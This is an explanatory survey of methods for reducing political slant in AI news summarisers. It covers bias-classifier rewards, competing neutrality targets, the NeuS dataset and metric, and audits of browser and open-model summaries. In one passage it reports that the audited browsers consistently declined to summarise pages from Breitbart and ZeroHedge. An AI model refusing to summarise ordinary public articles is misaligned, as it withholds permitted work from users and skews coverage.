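# Training summarisers to reduce political bias with bias-classifier rewards

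## Political bias in summaries and the meanings of a neutral summary

A summariser is a computer model that writes a shorter version of one or more documents. News apps, chatbots and web browsers use summarisers to condense political reporting. Readers who trust a summary have little reason to open the original article, so any political slant in the summary matters. A text has political slant to the degree that its selection of facts, wording or emphasis favours one political side.

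Researchers in natural language processing have looked for ways to reduce this slant. One method uses a bias classifier, a second model that labels a text's political leaning as, for example, liberal or conservative. The classifier scores the summariser's output, and training makes the summariser more likely to write summaries that score well. Researchers must first decide which score counts as good. They have given several answers, and a summary that satisfies one can fail another.

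### How a summary acquires slant

Early summarisers were mostly extractive, meaning they copied whole sentences from the source. Current ones are mostly abstractive, meaning they write new sentences using a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. An extractive summariser can slant a summary only through its choice of sentences, but an abstractive one can also reword the source or add claims that the source doesn't make.

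An invented article reports that a state senate has voted 31 to 18 to raise the minimum wage to $17 an hour. A union expects higher pay for 200,000 workers, and a restaurant association expects job losses. A summariser could slant its account through selection: "The senate raised the minimum wage to $17, which a union expects to lift pay for 200,000 workers." This is accurate but omits the restaurant association's prediction. It could slant the account through wording: "The senate rammed through a $17 minimum wage." Or it could add framing that the article lacks: "The senate raised the minimum wage to $17, its latest favour to organised labour."

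*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-used study of neutral news summaries, took two of these categories from media research. It calls slanted selection informational bias and slanted word choice lexical bias. *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (Bang, Lee and Fung, 2023) gives the choice between "protest" and "riot" as an example of lexical bias. *NeuS* also found invented framing in the output of the summarisers it tested. One source reported that President Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story, and a summariser turned this into a series of angry tweets about the "fake news media", with quotations that are not in the source. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model was repeating text memorised in training.

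Checking a summary for factual errors will catch some of this, mainly the inventions, but does little to detect selective coverage. *P3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that summarisers with high scores for factual consistency still covered only certain sides of an argument. Definitions of bias can also miss omissions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) audits summarising tools in web browsers. It defines ideological bias as slant in a text's framing, tone or evaluative language, which fits loaded wording better than missing content.

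### Terms for steering a summariser

Controllable summarisation means making a summariser meet some requirement beyond brevity and accuracy, such as a fixed length, a focus on one person or a particular political leaning. The easiest method is prompting, which adds the requirement to the instructions that accompany the article ("summarise this without taking sides") and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes a model that already writes fluently by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps articles paired with summaries that experts consider neutral, until it imitates them.

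Reinforcement learning doesn't need example summaries to imitate. The summariser writes a summary, the summary receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more probable. The reward can come from a person, a formula or another model. Here a bias classifier supplies it, or at least the part that concerns politics.

A classifier can score a text's political leaning because it produces a number as well as a label. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to sort news articles into liberal and conservative, and used the probability it gave to "conservative" as the text's polarity score, from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). A score of 0.9 means that the classifier gives the "conservative" label a 90% probability, not that nine-tenths of the text is conservative.

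### Four targets

Write s for the polarity score, y for the summary and x for the input documents. The midpoint target asks every summary to score halfway between the two sides, whatever the input was. Training then tries to minimise

|s(y) − 0.5|

The proportional target asks the summary to lean as far as its inputs lean on average, so training tries to minimise

|s(y) − mean s(x)|

Lei and colleagues use the negative of this second distance, so that the reward rises as the summary improves.

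The equal-representation target requires each side's views to fill the same proportion of the summary. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to r groups, each of which should account for 1/r of the summary, regardless of the source. The paper calls this equal fairness and contrasts it with ratio fairness, under which the shares in the summary match those in the source. Ratio fairness is similar to the proportional target, but it uses shares of text, whereas Lei and colleagues compare scores.

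Under the source-stance target, a summary of one article should keep that article's stance. Liu and colleagues argue for this target. They label the article and summary as left, centre or right and count a success when the labels match. With polarity scores, the summary's score should equal the article's, s(y) = s(x), which is the proportional formula with one input.

Now suppose four articles cover the minimum-wage vote and a classifier scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Three favour the rise and one opposes it. The proportional target is the mean score, 0.35, while the midpoint target stays at 0.5.

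A summary that meets the proportional target would report the vote, give most of its remaining space to the expected gains in pay, and cover the feared job losses more briefly. Readers would think the coverage mostly welcomed the rise. A summary that meets the midpoint target might give both predictions the same weight. It might also omit both and report only the vote and the new wage, since a classifier may well return a score near 0.5 when it finds no sign of either side. The equal-representation target requires similar space for the union and the restaurant association, which rules out this bare version if each side's share must be above zero. A summary that includes both would probably also score near 0.5, but it might not, because the classifier responds to wording as well as to who is quoted. The source-stance target gives no single answer for the four articles together. Applied to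 each article separately, it requires four summaries that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

No summary can meet the first two targets at once, because a text has only one polarity score and the targets are 0.35 and 0.5. Choosing a score between them does not reduce the combined distance from the targets, which is 0.15 anywhere in that range and larger outside it. The targets coincide only when the inputs average 0.5.

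Measurements of real summarisers show a similar conflict. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 language models from three families on sets of news articles labelled left, centre and right. It measured equal fairness as the gap between the most and least represented leanings among the summary's sentences. For ratio fairness, it compared the mix of labels in the input with a classifier's reading of the whole summary. It also measured neutralisation, the percentage of sentences with neutral sentiment. No family did well on every measure, and the paper treats the trade-offs as inherent. Some of the conflict may arise because equal fairness is measured on sentences and ratio fairness on the whole summary, but the arithmetic above suggests that better measurement would not remove it.

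### Arguments for and against each target

The midpoint target fits a familiar idea of what a neutral summary is for. Lee and colleagues want to give readers an unbiased understanding of an issue before they turn to individual articles. The target also has the practical advantage of staying the same when a search engine happens to return five liberal articles and one conservative one. But if the inputs all lean one way, with every article scoring 0.1, for example, the summariser can reach 0.5 only by reducing the story to bare facts or by adding conservative material that no source contained, and adding material is one of the ways summaries become slanted.

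Where the political middle lies also depends on who is judging. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, cite a British poll on the BBC. Among left-wing respondents, 41% thought the broadcaster leaned right and 9% thought it leaned left, while among right-wing respondents, 14% thought it leaned right and 50% left. They add that support for universal healthcare counts as left-wing in the United States but is common among mainstream conservative parties in Europe. A classifier's score of 0.5 therefore represents the political middle of the country and period that produced its training labels. Menzner and Leidner would rather drop the left-right scale and look for specific techniques of bias in individual sentences.

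The proportional target does not require choosing a middle position. Lei and colleagues defend it by observing that summarisers of product reviews tended to exaggerate the majority opinion and drop the minority one, while human writers kept closer to the balance of the reviews. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary should keep its source's distribution of views because its purpose is to compress that source. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) made an earlier argument in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, which studied extractive summaries of tweets. Under proportional representation, a tweet's chance of selection does not depend on which group wrote it. They also offer a looser version, borrowed from American employment regulators, in which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest rate for any group.

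The proportional target counts documents even when they repeat one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, describe a set of reviews in which the 67% that are positive mostly discuss the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative spread evenly over four. To keep the proportions right, a summary has to make the same positive point twice. A summary that mentions each point once covers more of what reviewers said, yet scores as less fair on the proportional measure. The problem is severe in news because outlets reprint agency copy, which can move the target without any change in opinion. If the two articles scoring 0.2 in the minimum-wage example are the same agency story, removing the duplicate moves the target from 0.35 to 0.40. Adding a reprint of the conservative article to the original four moves it to 0.46.

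Li and colleagues instead propose a measure called equal coverage, under which a document's chance of being covered in the summary should not depend on its political side. A model estimates whether a document supports a given summary sentence. One sentence can cover several documents that agree, so a view does not need more space just because more documents repeat it. In their human evaluation, this measure matched people's judgements of fairness better than proportional representation did. However, the evaluation used 25 sets of product reviews rather than political documents, partly because untrained people find it easier to tell praise from complaint than left from right.

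They also point out that, for every target that uses a distance, the average distance doesn't show whether a summariser consistently leans one way, because the absolute value removes the direction of each error. A summariser that always lands 0.1 to the left of its target has an average distance of 0.1, and so does one that lands 0.1 to the left half the time and 0.1 to the right the other half. Only the first gives a daily reader a steady political push. Detecting that push requires keeping the sign of each error and averaging over many summaries.

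Dash and colleagues argue for equal representation on the grounds that groups whose contributions are of comparable quality deserve equal exposure, and they checked that tweets from the different groups in their data were of similar textual quality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that readers like this kind of balance. Its definition of neutrality first excludes any response that could win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues. The answers that most often met the definition gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less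 than five percentage points on average. The participants were rating answers to questions rather than summaries of articles, so they had no source text to check for omissions.

Equal representation is awkward when the groups differ greatly in size. Dash and colleagues use one collection of tweets from the 2016 presidential election in which 62% are pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral. In a summary of 50 tweets, the neutral group would get about 17 places under equal representation and about four under proportional representation. Dash and colleagues do not recommend one notion over the other, and say that different applications may need different ones.

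Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, ask for two summaries from the same mixed set of opinion pieces, one of the left's view and one of the right's. The summariser therefore doesn't have to divide space between the sides or blend them into one text. However, the models they tested had trouble staying faithful to the side they were supposed to represent, and readers have to weigh the two views themselves.

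Under the source-stance target, a faithful summary preserves the writer's point of view along with the facts. Liu and colleagues argue for this target and explicitly reject producing only neutral summaries. This seems right for an opinion column, because a neutral summary of an argument for abolishing a tax would misreport the column. The case is weaker for news reporting, because a summariser could meet the target while giving partisan summaries to a reader who follows only partisan outlets. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the technique they use to keep a summary to its source's stance can push it towards an extreme instead.

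### When the sides differ in factual support

A more serious problem with all four targets is that polarity scores and shares of text measure leaning, not whether a claim is true. Suppose three articles report that an official audit found 12 invalid ballots in an election, and a fourth asserts, without evidence, that thousands of votes were stolen. The equal-representation target requires giving the assertion as much room as the audit, and a summariser trained on the midpoint target may do the same to reach 0.5. This is usually called false balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists it as a technique of political bias and describes it as giving equal time and weight to unequal arguments, with a consensus view and a fringe view presented as equally valid. By that definition, training a summariser to meet its target can make it biased.

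The proportional target gives a better result in this example, but only by luck. If three of the four articles had repeated the claim about stolen votes, the proportional target would have favoured the claim. The source-stance target reproduces whatever the article says.

Stray and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting neutrality to disputes over values. Their 20 issues include whether to favour carbon taxes, but leave out factual questions such as whether climate change is occurring. This works for a survey because its designers choose the questions, but a summariser has to handle whatever articles it is given. A single paragraph about a carbon tax may contain a forecast of emissions, an estimate of household costs and an appeal to fairness. Extra rewards for accuracy do not automatically solve this. Lei and colleagues add a reward for preserving content, but it measures how similar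 the summary is to its inputs, so an unsupported claim passes if it appears in an input. To guard against false balance, a training method would need some outside source of evidence about the claims.

### The NeuS task, data and metric

Most experiments on neutral political summaries need articles that disagree about the same event and an example of a neutral account. Lee and colleagues found both on AllSides, a website that shows American coverage of an event from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet, alongside a short roundup by its own expert writers. Their task, also called NeuS, is to summarise the three articles, keeping the important information while removing as much framing bias as possible. The expert roundup serves as the reference summary for training and comparison.

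The differences within a triplet are often small. For a story about military aid to Ukraine, the left-leaning headline was that Trump had "ordered" a hold, while the right-leaning one was the administration's claim that the aid had "stalled" over corruption concerns. Lee and colleagues warn that the centre article is not neutral either, because its editors also made choices. They observed that headlines show an article's framing especially clearly, so their model writes a neutral title before the summary.

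The original paper describes 3,564 triplets, but Bang and colleagues give the dataset's size as 3,066. Later studies, including that of Lei and colleagues, use a released version of that smaller size, split into 2,452 triplets for training, 307 for development and 307 for testing. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) still called NeuS the only dataset available for neutralised summarisation. Much of the evidence in this field therefore rests on a few hundred English-language test cases about American politics, for which one website's writers decided what counts as neutral.

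To measure framing bias, Lee and colleagues use a dictionary that rates words for valence (how positive or negative they are) and for arousal (how strongly they stir the reader), among other things. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Remove from the generated summary every word that also appears in the expert's reference.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35, which discards the emotionally flat ones.
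3. Add up the arousal ratings of the positive words and of the negative words separately, then combine the two sums.
4. Average the results over the test set. Lower is better.

Suppose the reference reads "The senate voted to raise the minimum wage" and the summariser writes "The senate rammed through a disastrous wage bill". The metric first removes "the", "senate" and "wage" because the reference contains them, then "through", "a" and "bill" because they are neutral. If the dictionary gave "rammed" an arousal of 0.7 and "disastrous" 0.8 (invented figures), the summary would score 1.5. The metric removes words found in the reference because some news is grim however anyone reports it. An account of a terrorist attack must use negative words, and the metric should penalise only those that the neutral reference doesn't contain.

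Lee and colleagues checked the metric against human judgement on 50 pairs of summaries, asking three people per pair which summary was more biased. They chose people from outside the United States who considered themselves impartial towards its parties. The metric agreed with the majority in 80% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.64. That is respectable agreement for a metric based on a word list, though the sample is small.

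The metric measures emotionally charged language, whichever side that language favours. "Heroic" and "disastrous" both raise the score, so it cannot tell a liberal summary from a conservative one. It also adds up ratings without dividing by length, which puts longer summaries at a disadvantage. It barely detects bias in which facts a summary includes. The summary that quoted the union and dropped the restaurants used calm words and would score close to zero. The 2025 study of event relation graphs therefore uses arousal to measure only lexical bias and a separate polarisation score to measure bias in content. Huang and colleagues' neutralisation measure also assesses tone, but it counts neutral sentences without using a reference, so its results are not comparable with NeuS scores.

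NeuS is of limited use for choosing between the proportional and midpoint targets, because each triplet contains one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. If a classifier gives the left article 0 and the right article 1, the average of the three must lie between 0.33 and 0.67, depending on the centre article, so the two targets differ by at most 0.17. The experts' summaries do not show which target they match. Their polarity, as measured by Lei and colleagues' classifier, differs from the average of their inputs by 0.15 on average, almost as much as the largest possible gap between the targets. Because the triplets are balanced, a summariser that does well on NeuS has had little exposure to lopsided coverage like the four minimum-wage articles, where the choice of target matters most.

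## How politically biased summarisers are before any correction

Audits disagree about whether summarisers add slant or remove it, and about which side they favour. A 2026 audit of three browsers tested the button that many people now use to summarise one article at a time, while some other studies gave models several articles, tweets or speeches at once.

### Summaries in web browsers

Xia and colleagues sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity Comet, triggered the browser's built-in summary function and saved the summary. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total.

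OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labelled the ideological bias of every article and summary on a five-point scale from −2 (far left) through 0 (centre) to 2 (far right). It also labelled each text's stance towards Democrats and towards Republicans as negative, neutral or positive. The audit counts a move towards 0 as a reduction in bias, so in effect it tests the midpoint target on each article separately.

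On average, 30.8% of ideologically biased articles received a more neutral summary. The figure for neutral articles that gained bias is 2.6%, but this seems to be the average of two rates, one for gaining a left slant and one for gaining a right slant. Xia and colleagues also report that 94.7% of neutral articles kept a neutral summary, so 5.3% gained a slant. Even at that higher rate, the average browser toned down about 1,650 articles and added slant to about 440. Under the source-stance target, the conclusion would be reversed, because every toned-down opinion column would count as a failure.

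Browsers differed more than the averages suggest. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome's rates were nearly equal (28% and 30%), as were Comet's (19% and 21%). The table gives the share of texts with each kind of label. Its last column averages the labels, so it shows the direction of the slant.

| Texts | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Average label |
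|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | −0.02 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | −0.06 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | −0.01 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | 0.00 |

Edge wrote the most neutral summaries and also moved the average furthest to the left, though only slightly on a scale from −2 to 2. Comet hardly changed the totals because it toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles but slanted enough neutral ones to replace most of them.

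The imbalance is clearer in the labels for the two parties. Summarisers were more likely to tone down praise of Republicans than criticism of them. Summaries were more neutral than the source for 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates for Democrats were similar, at 34.9% for pro-Democrat articles and 33.3% for anti-Democrat ones.

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise for a party usually came through framing, emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summariser can drop without losing the story, but criticism was often the story. Anti-Republican articles also tended to consist entirely of criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that favoured Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of anti-Democratic articles also had a pro-Republican label, while 14% of anti-Republican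 articles had a pro-Democratic one.

On this account, much of the imbalance comes from how journalists write rather than from the summarisers. That is plausible, but it rests on just 20 articles, and Xia and colleagues say only that it explains part of the gap. How journalists write cannot explain why Edge toned down 53% of pro-Republican articles while Chrome toned down 40% of the same articles and Comet 31%. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it introduced the summary as neutral instead for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may have a bias of its own.

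The effect on someone who reads many summaries depends on the mix of articles as well as these rates. Anti-Republican articles outnumbered pro-Republican ones by five to one in the sample, so the summarisers toned down criticism of Republicans more often than praise, in about 950 articles compared with 340 per browser on average. The average stance towards Republicans became less negative in all three browsers. But the ratio of anti-Republican to pro-Republican summaries stayed near five to one in Chrome and Comet and rose to about seven to one in Edge. Whether Edge treated Republicans worse therefore depends on which measure is used.

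The direction of the bias also varied by topic. Among neutral articles about gender and diversity policy, 14% received left-leaning summaries and 3% received right-leaning ones. In coverage of Israel and the Middle East, the summarisers toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, a net shift to the right. An average near zero can hide these opposing shifts from a reader who follows only one subject.

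The audit measured factual accuracy separately. In an average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out the remaining 14.7%. A manual check of 880 sentences traced most errors to loose wording, overinterpretation, or statements credited to the wrong person. Only about 1% of all sentences were wholly invented. Accuracy barely differed between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Edge was the most accurate browser, at 88.3%, but also the least even-handed, which confirms that checking for factual errors is a poor test of slant.

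Xia and colleagues also had to leave out two sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. A refusal produces no text to score, so the audit's figures do not reflect which sites the browsers decline to summarise.

### Summaries of balanced sets of articles

A summariser given several articles may draw on some more than others. Huang and colleagues studied this by testing 13 open models, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, on 742 full-length articles about 181 news events. In their basic prompt, they asked for a comprehensive summary without mentioning politics or neutrality.

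One test used equal numbers of articles from left, centre and right outlets. A bias classifier then estimated each leaning's share of the summaries. The target was equal representation, so each share should be about 0.33. Because the input was balanced, a summary that kept its proportions would also meet this target.

No model came close on centre content, which ranged from 0.041 to 0.223. What replaced it depended on the family and size of the model:

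| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 |

(A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.) All four Llama models favoured the right. The smallest Qwen model favoured the left and the largest the right. The smallest Gemma model was fairly balanced, and the three larger ones leaned right. These results don't suggest that larger models are more balanced.

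Only about 40% of the sentences in these summaries had a neutral tone, slightly fewer than in the source articles. In the browser audit, by contrast, the summaries were more neutral in tone than their sources.

The shortage of centre content is less certain than the table suggests. The benchmark of 0.33 comes from the ratings of the outlets, not from running the classifier on the articles. If the classifier rarely labels texts as short as a summary "centre", even perfectly faithful summaries would look polarised. The differences between models are safer evidence, since the same classifier scored all of them, and underusing that label would not by itself make one model look left-leaning and another right-leaning.

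### Neutral summaries compared with partisan texts

A researcher can test for bias by checking whether a supposedly neutral summary is closer to one side's writing, rather than assigning each summary a leaning. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) used this method and reported "pro-Democratic biases" in several well-known models.

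They collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) each summarised every article three times: once from a Democratic viewpoint, once from a Republican viewpoint and once neutrally. Vijay and colleagues then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set. Their polarisation index is

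P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

where diff is the classifier's success at telling the two sets apart. Suppose it could separate neutral from Democratic summaries 80% of the time, and neutral from Republican ones 84% of the time (invented figures). P would be −4 percentage points, and the negative sign would mean that the neutral summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones.

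The average index was negative on all five issues, from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns. The most extreme value was −9.49%, also for guns, followed by −6.14% for healthcare. In one example, the neutral summary of a story about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico advocated gun control in almost the same words as the Democratic version.

This is a version of the midpoint target, with the weakness that the model itself generates both ends of the scale. A model that exaggerates when imitating a Republican would produce Republican summaries that are easy to spot, which would push the index below zero even if its neutral summaries were perfectly balanced. The result shows that these models' neutral writing resembles what they write when imitating a Democrat. It is weaker evidence about how real Democrats and Republicans would see the summaries. All four models also date from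 2023 or earlier.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) avoided the problem of imitation by using real articles as the left and right ends of its scale. For each of 1,018 events covered by left, centre and right outlets, four models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) wrote neutral summaries of the centre article. The study then measured how close each summary was to the left and right articles using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

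Most summaries were about equally close to the left and the right. Gemini's were relatively the closest to the right and GPT's the closest to the left, but the gap between these two models averaged only 0.005 on a measure with a maximum of 1. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did not differ significantly from one another.

The design ranks models better than it places any of them on the political spectrum. If a centre article resembles the right-wing coverage, a faithful summary will too. This resemblance cannot explain differences between models, because all four summarised the same articles. Similar embeddings may also reflect shared subject matter more than shared slant, so a noticeably slanted summary could still score as neutral.

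### Earlier experiments with names and tweets

The audits above cannot easily separate a summariser's own tendencies from the content of the articles. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, separated them by replacing politicians' names in articles and comparing the summaries of the original and altered versions. They used 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, all from 2020 and 2021. They replaced each politician's name with the other's, or with Obama's or Bush's.

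Zhou and Tan tested four summarisers that predate today's chatbots, one extractive and three abstractive. The abstractive ones named Trump less often than another president in the same article, and were less likely to use the word "administration" about him. The differences were largest in articles that focused on the politician. Zhou and Tan explicitly decline to call this a bias against Trump or conservatives. Naming a president less often in a critical story could even help him. Their test checks whether a summariser treats two politicians alike, which doesn't match any of the four targets. They leave open how alike the treatment should be, since some differences might be justified.

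A year later, researchers looked at what happens to slant when a model learns to summarise. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, worked with tweets and three older model families, BART, T5 and GPT-2. They tested the proportional target, using shares of text rather than polarity scores. If T is the share of input tweets from one side and S is the share of summary sentences from that side, their measure is

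bias = [(T_left − T_right) − (S_left − S_right)] / 2

If half the tweets and 70% of the summary are left-leaning, the bias is (0 − 0.4)/2 = −0.2. The minus sign means the summary over-represents left-leaning content. With only two sides, the formula reduces to T_left − S_left.

Most of the models showed some bias before they were trained on the task, and fine-tuning them to summarise tweets increased it. Updating only a small number of parameters, for example in extra layers added to the model, led to less bias than the usual method of updating all of them, although the training data then had to cover a good variety of topics. Ordinary training with no political purpose can therefore change a summariser's slant. A fair test of any correction needs to compare the corrected model with one that has had the same amount of ordinary training, because a comparison with the model before fine-tuning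 would mix the effect of the correction with that of ordinary training.

### Debates in the European Parliament

All of these studies used American politics. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied the European Parliament, which has too many parties and languages to fit a scale from Democrat to Republican. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. The summarisers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and a small Gemma 3 model.

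Their measure uses a separate model to reconstruct what each speaker in a debate said from the summary alone. A similarity score then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. The score drops if the summary omits the speaker or credits the speech to someone else. Every speaker should be equally well represented, whatever their party, so a party with more speakers can take up more of the summary. The measure resembles the equal-coverage measure that Li and colleagues proposed for reviews.

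The summaries covered speeches by members of left-of-centre parties more completely than those by members of other parties. The difference was clearest in the two Claude models, and it came mainly from leaving out more of what other parties' speakers had said, rather than distorting it. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for speaking order, since a party could be covered less fully just because its members tended to speak at an unfavourable moment. Order mattered a great deal, and its effect varied by model. The Claude models represented early speakers better, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured late ones and left out many in the middle entirely. With Phi-4, the party difference appeared only when the researchers summarised each speech separately before combining the results, because the one-step summaries had dropped too many speakers to compare parties. The summaries also tended to represent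 speakers of languages other than English less well.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of news articles made no significant difference in any of 195 tests. This may be because their inputs were shorter. Their sets averaged about four articles and always contained fewer than 5,000 words, whereas a debate averaged 25 speeches.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly about what counts as success, as two tests of Qwen2.5-7B show. In the test with balanced news sets, its summaries contained 0.440 left, 0.082 centre and 0.478 right content, so the three groups were clearly not equally represented. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its summaries were mostly about equally close to left and right coverage, and so counted as neutral. Both results could be correct, because a summary made of nearly equal parts left and right material, with very little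 from the centre, is still halfway between the sides.

The instruments also define "centre" differently. In the browser audit, GPT-5.2 was instructed to treat "centre" as the absence of ideological bias and to disregard views that the writer only quotes. The classifier that Huang and colleagues used was trained on news articles labelled left, centre or right, so it rates a text as centre when it resembles the articles with that label. Some of the gap between 74.8% neutral summaries in Edge and 4.1% centre content in one Qwen model must come from this difference in definition. Scoring one set of summaries with both instruments would show how much, but neither audit did so.

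The summarisers had different opportunities to introduce slant because their inputs differed. In the browser audit, each summary condensed one article, and 60.8% of the articles were already neutral. A summariser given three conflicting reports must choose between them in almost every sentence. Vijay and colleagues selected five of the most divisive issues in American politics, where slant is presumably easier to find than in a general sample of political news.

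The models also differ in age and in how people access them. Most of the academic studies gave models a short prompt written by the researchers. The browsers are commercial products, and their makers may have added instructions or safety rules that outsiders cannot see. Xia and colleagues say they cannot tell from their audit whether the neutral tone comes from the underlying model, such instructions or the product's design.

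For these reasons, a finding about one model is a poor guide even to closely related models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most right-leaning of the four models in the 2025 comparison, and Google's larger Gemma models leaned strongly right on balanced news sets. Chrome's summaries also come from a Gemini model, but they toned down left-leaning and right-leaning articles at almost the same rate.

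## How a bias classifier scores text, and how accurate it is

Several of these audits used a model to judge political leaning, and they disagreed partly because those models differed. Classifier errors make an audit's results wrong, but they matter more in training, where the summariser learns them from the reward.

### From labelled articles to a polarity score

To build a bias classifier, researchers need thousands of texts labelled by political leaning. They also need an encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. Common choices are BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), a version of BERT with improved training. Both have already learned general patterns of English from unlabelled text, so researchers need the labelled texts only to train them to recognise political leaning.

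Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, describe the standard design, which works as follows:

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker at the start.
2. It computes a list of numbers, h, for that marker. This list represents the whole passage.
3. A final layer multiplies h by a table of learned weights, W, to produce one raw score for each class.
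4. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In symbols, the probabilities are softmax(hW). With two classes, they depend only on the gap between the raw scores:

p(conservative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − l))

where c is the raw conservative score and l the raw liberal one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A conservative lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

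During training, the classifier is penalised by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights and the encoder to reduce the average penalty. Ghosh and colleagues use this design to separate biased sentences from unbiased ones. Lei and colleagues use p(conservative) from a similar RoBERTa classifier as their polarity score.

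This score is a probability, so it does not necessarily reflect how strong the slant is. A mildly conservative article with clear signs of its leaning could score 0.98, while a strongly conservative one in unusual language scores 0.6. With only two classes, no training example is labelled 0.5, so a score near 0.5 can mean that the text is balanced, that it lacks political content or that the classifier is uncertain. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) suggests training models to place texts on a continuous scale instead, or to estimate support for each side separately. Either would suit the midpoint and proportional targets better, but would need more detailed labels than most collections have.

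### Scoring sentences or whole texts

For product reviews, Lei and colleagues use their classifier to score each sentence and then average the results. For politics, they score each article as a single text and average the article scores, then score the summary as a single text.

Suppose a summary of the minimum-wage vote has one sentence about the union's hopes, which scores 0.2, and one about the restaurants' fears, which scores 0.8. The average of the sentence scores is 0.5. If the classifier scores the whole summary at once, the result might be 0.3 or 0.7, because the encoder processes both sentences together and one may outweigh the other. Averaging makes it easy to see how each sentence affected the score, but it gives a five-word sentence as much weight as a forty-word one and ignores context, such as a second sentence that corrects the first.

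When encoders of this kind score a whole text, they usually process at most 512 tokens, or roughly 500 words. The news articles that Lei and colleagues used for training average 1,084 words by Volf and Simko's count, so the classifier reads only about the first half of a typical article. This may not matter much, since Volf and Simko halved the limit to 256 tokens and saw no measurable loss of accuracy.

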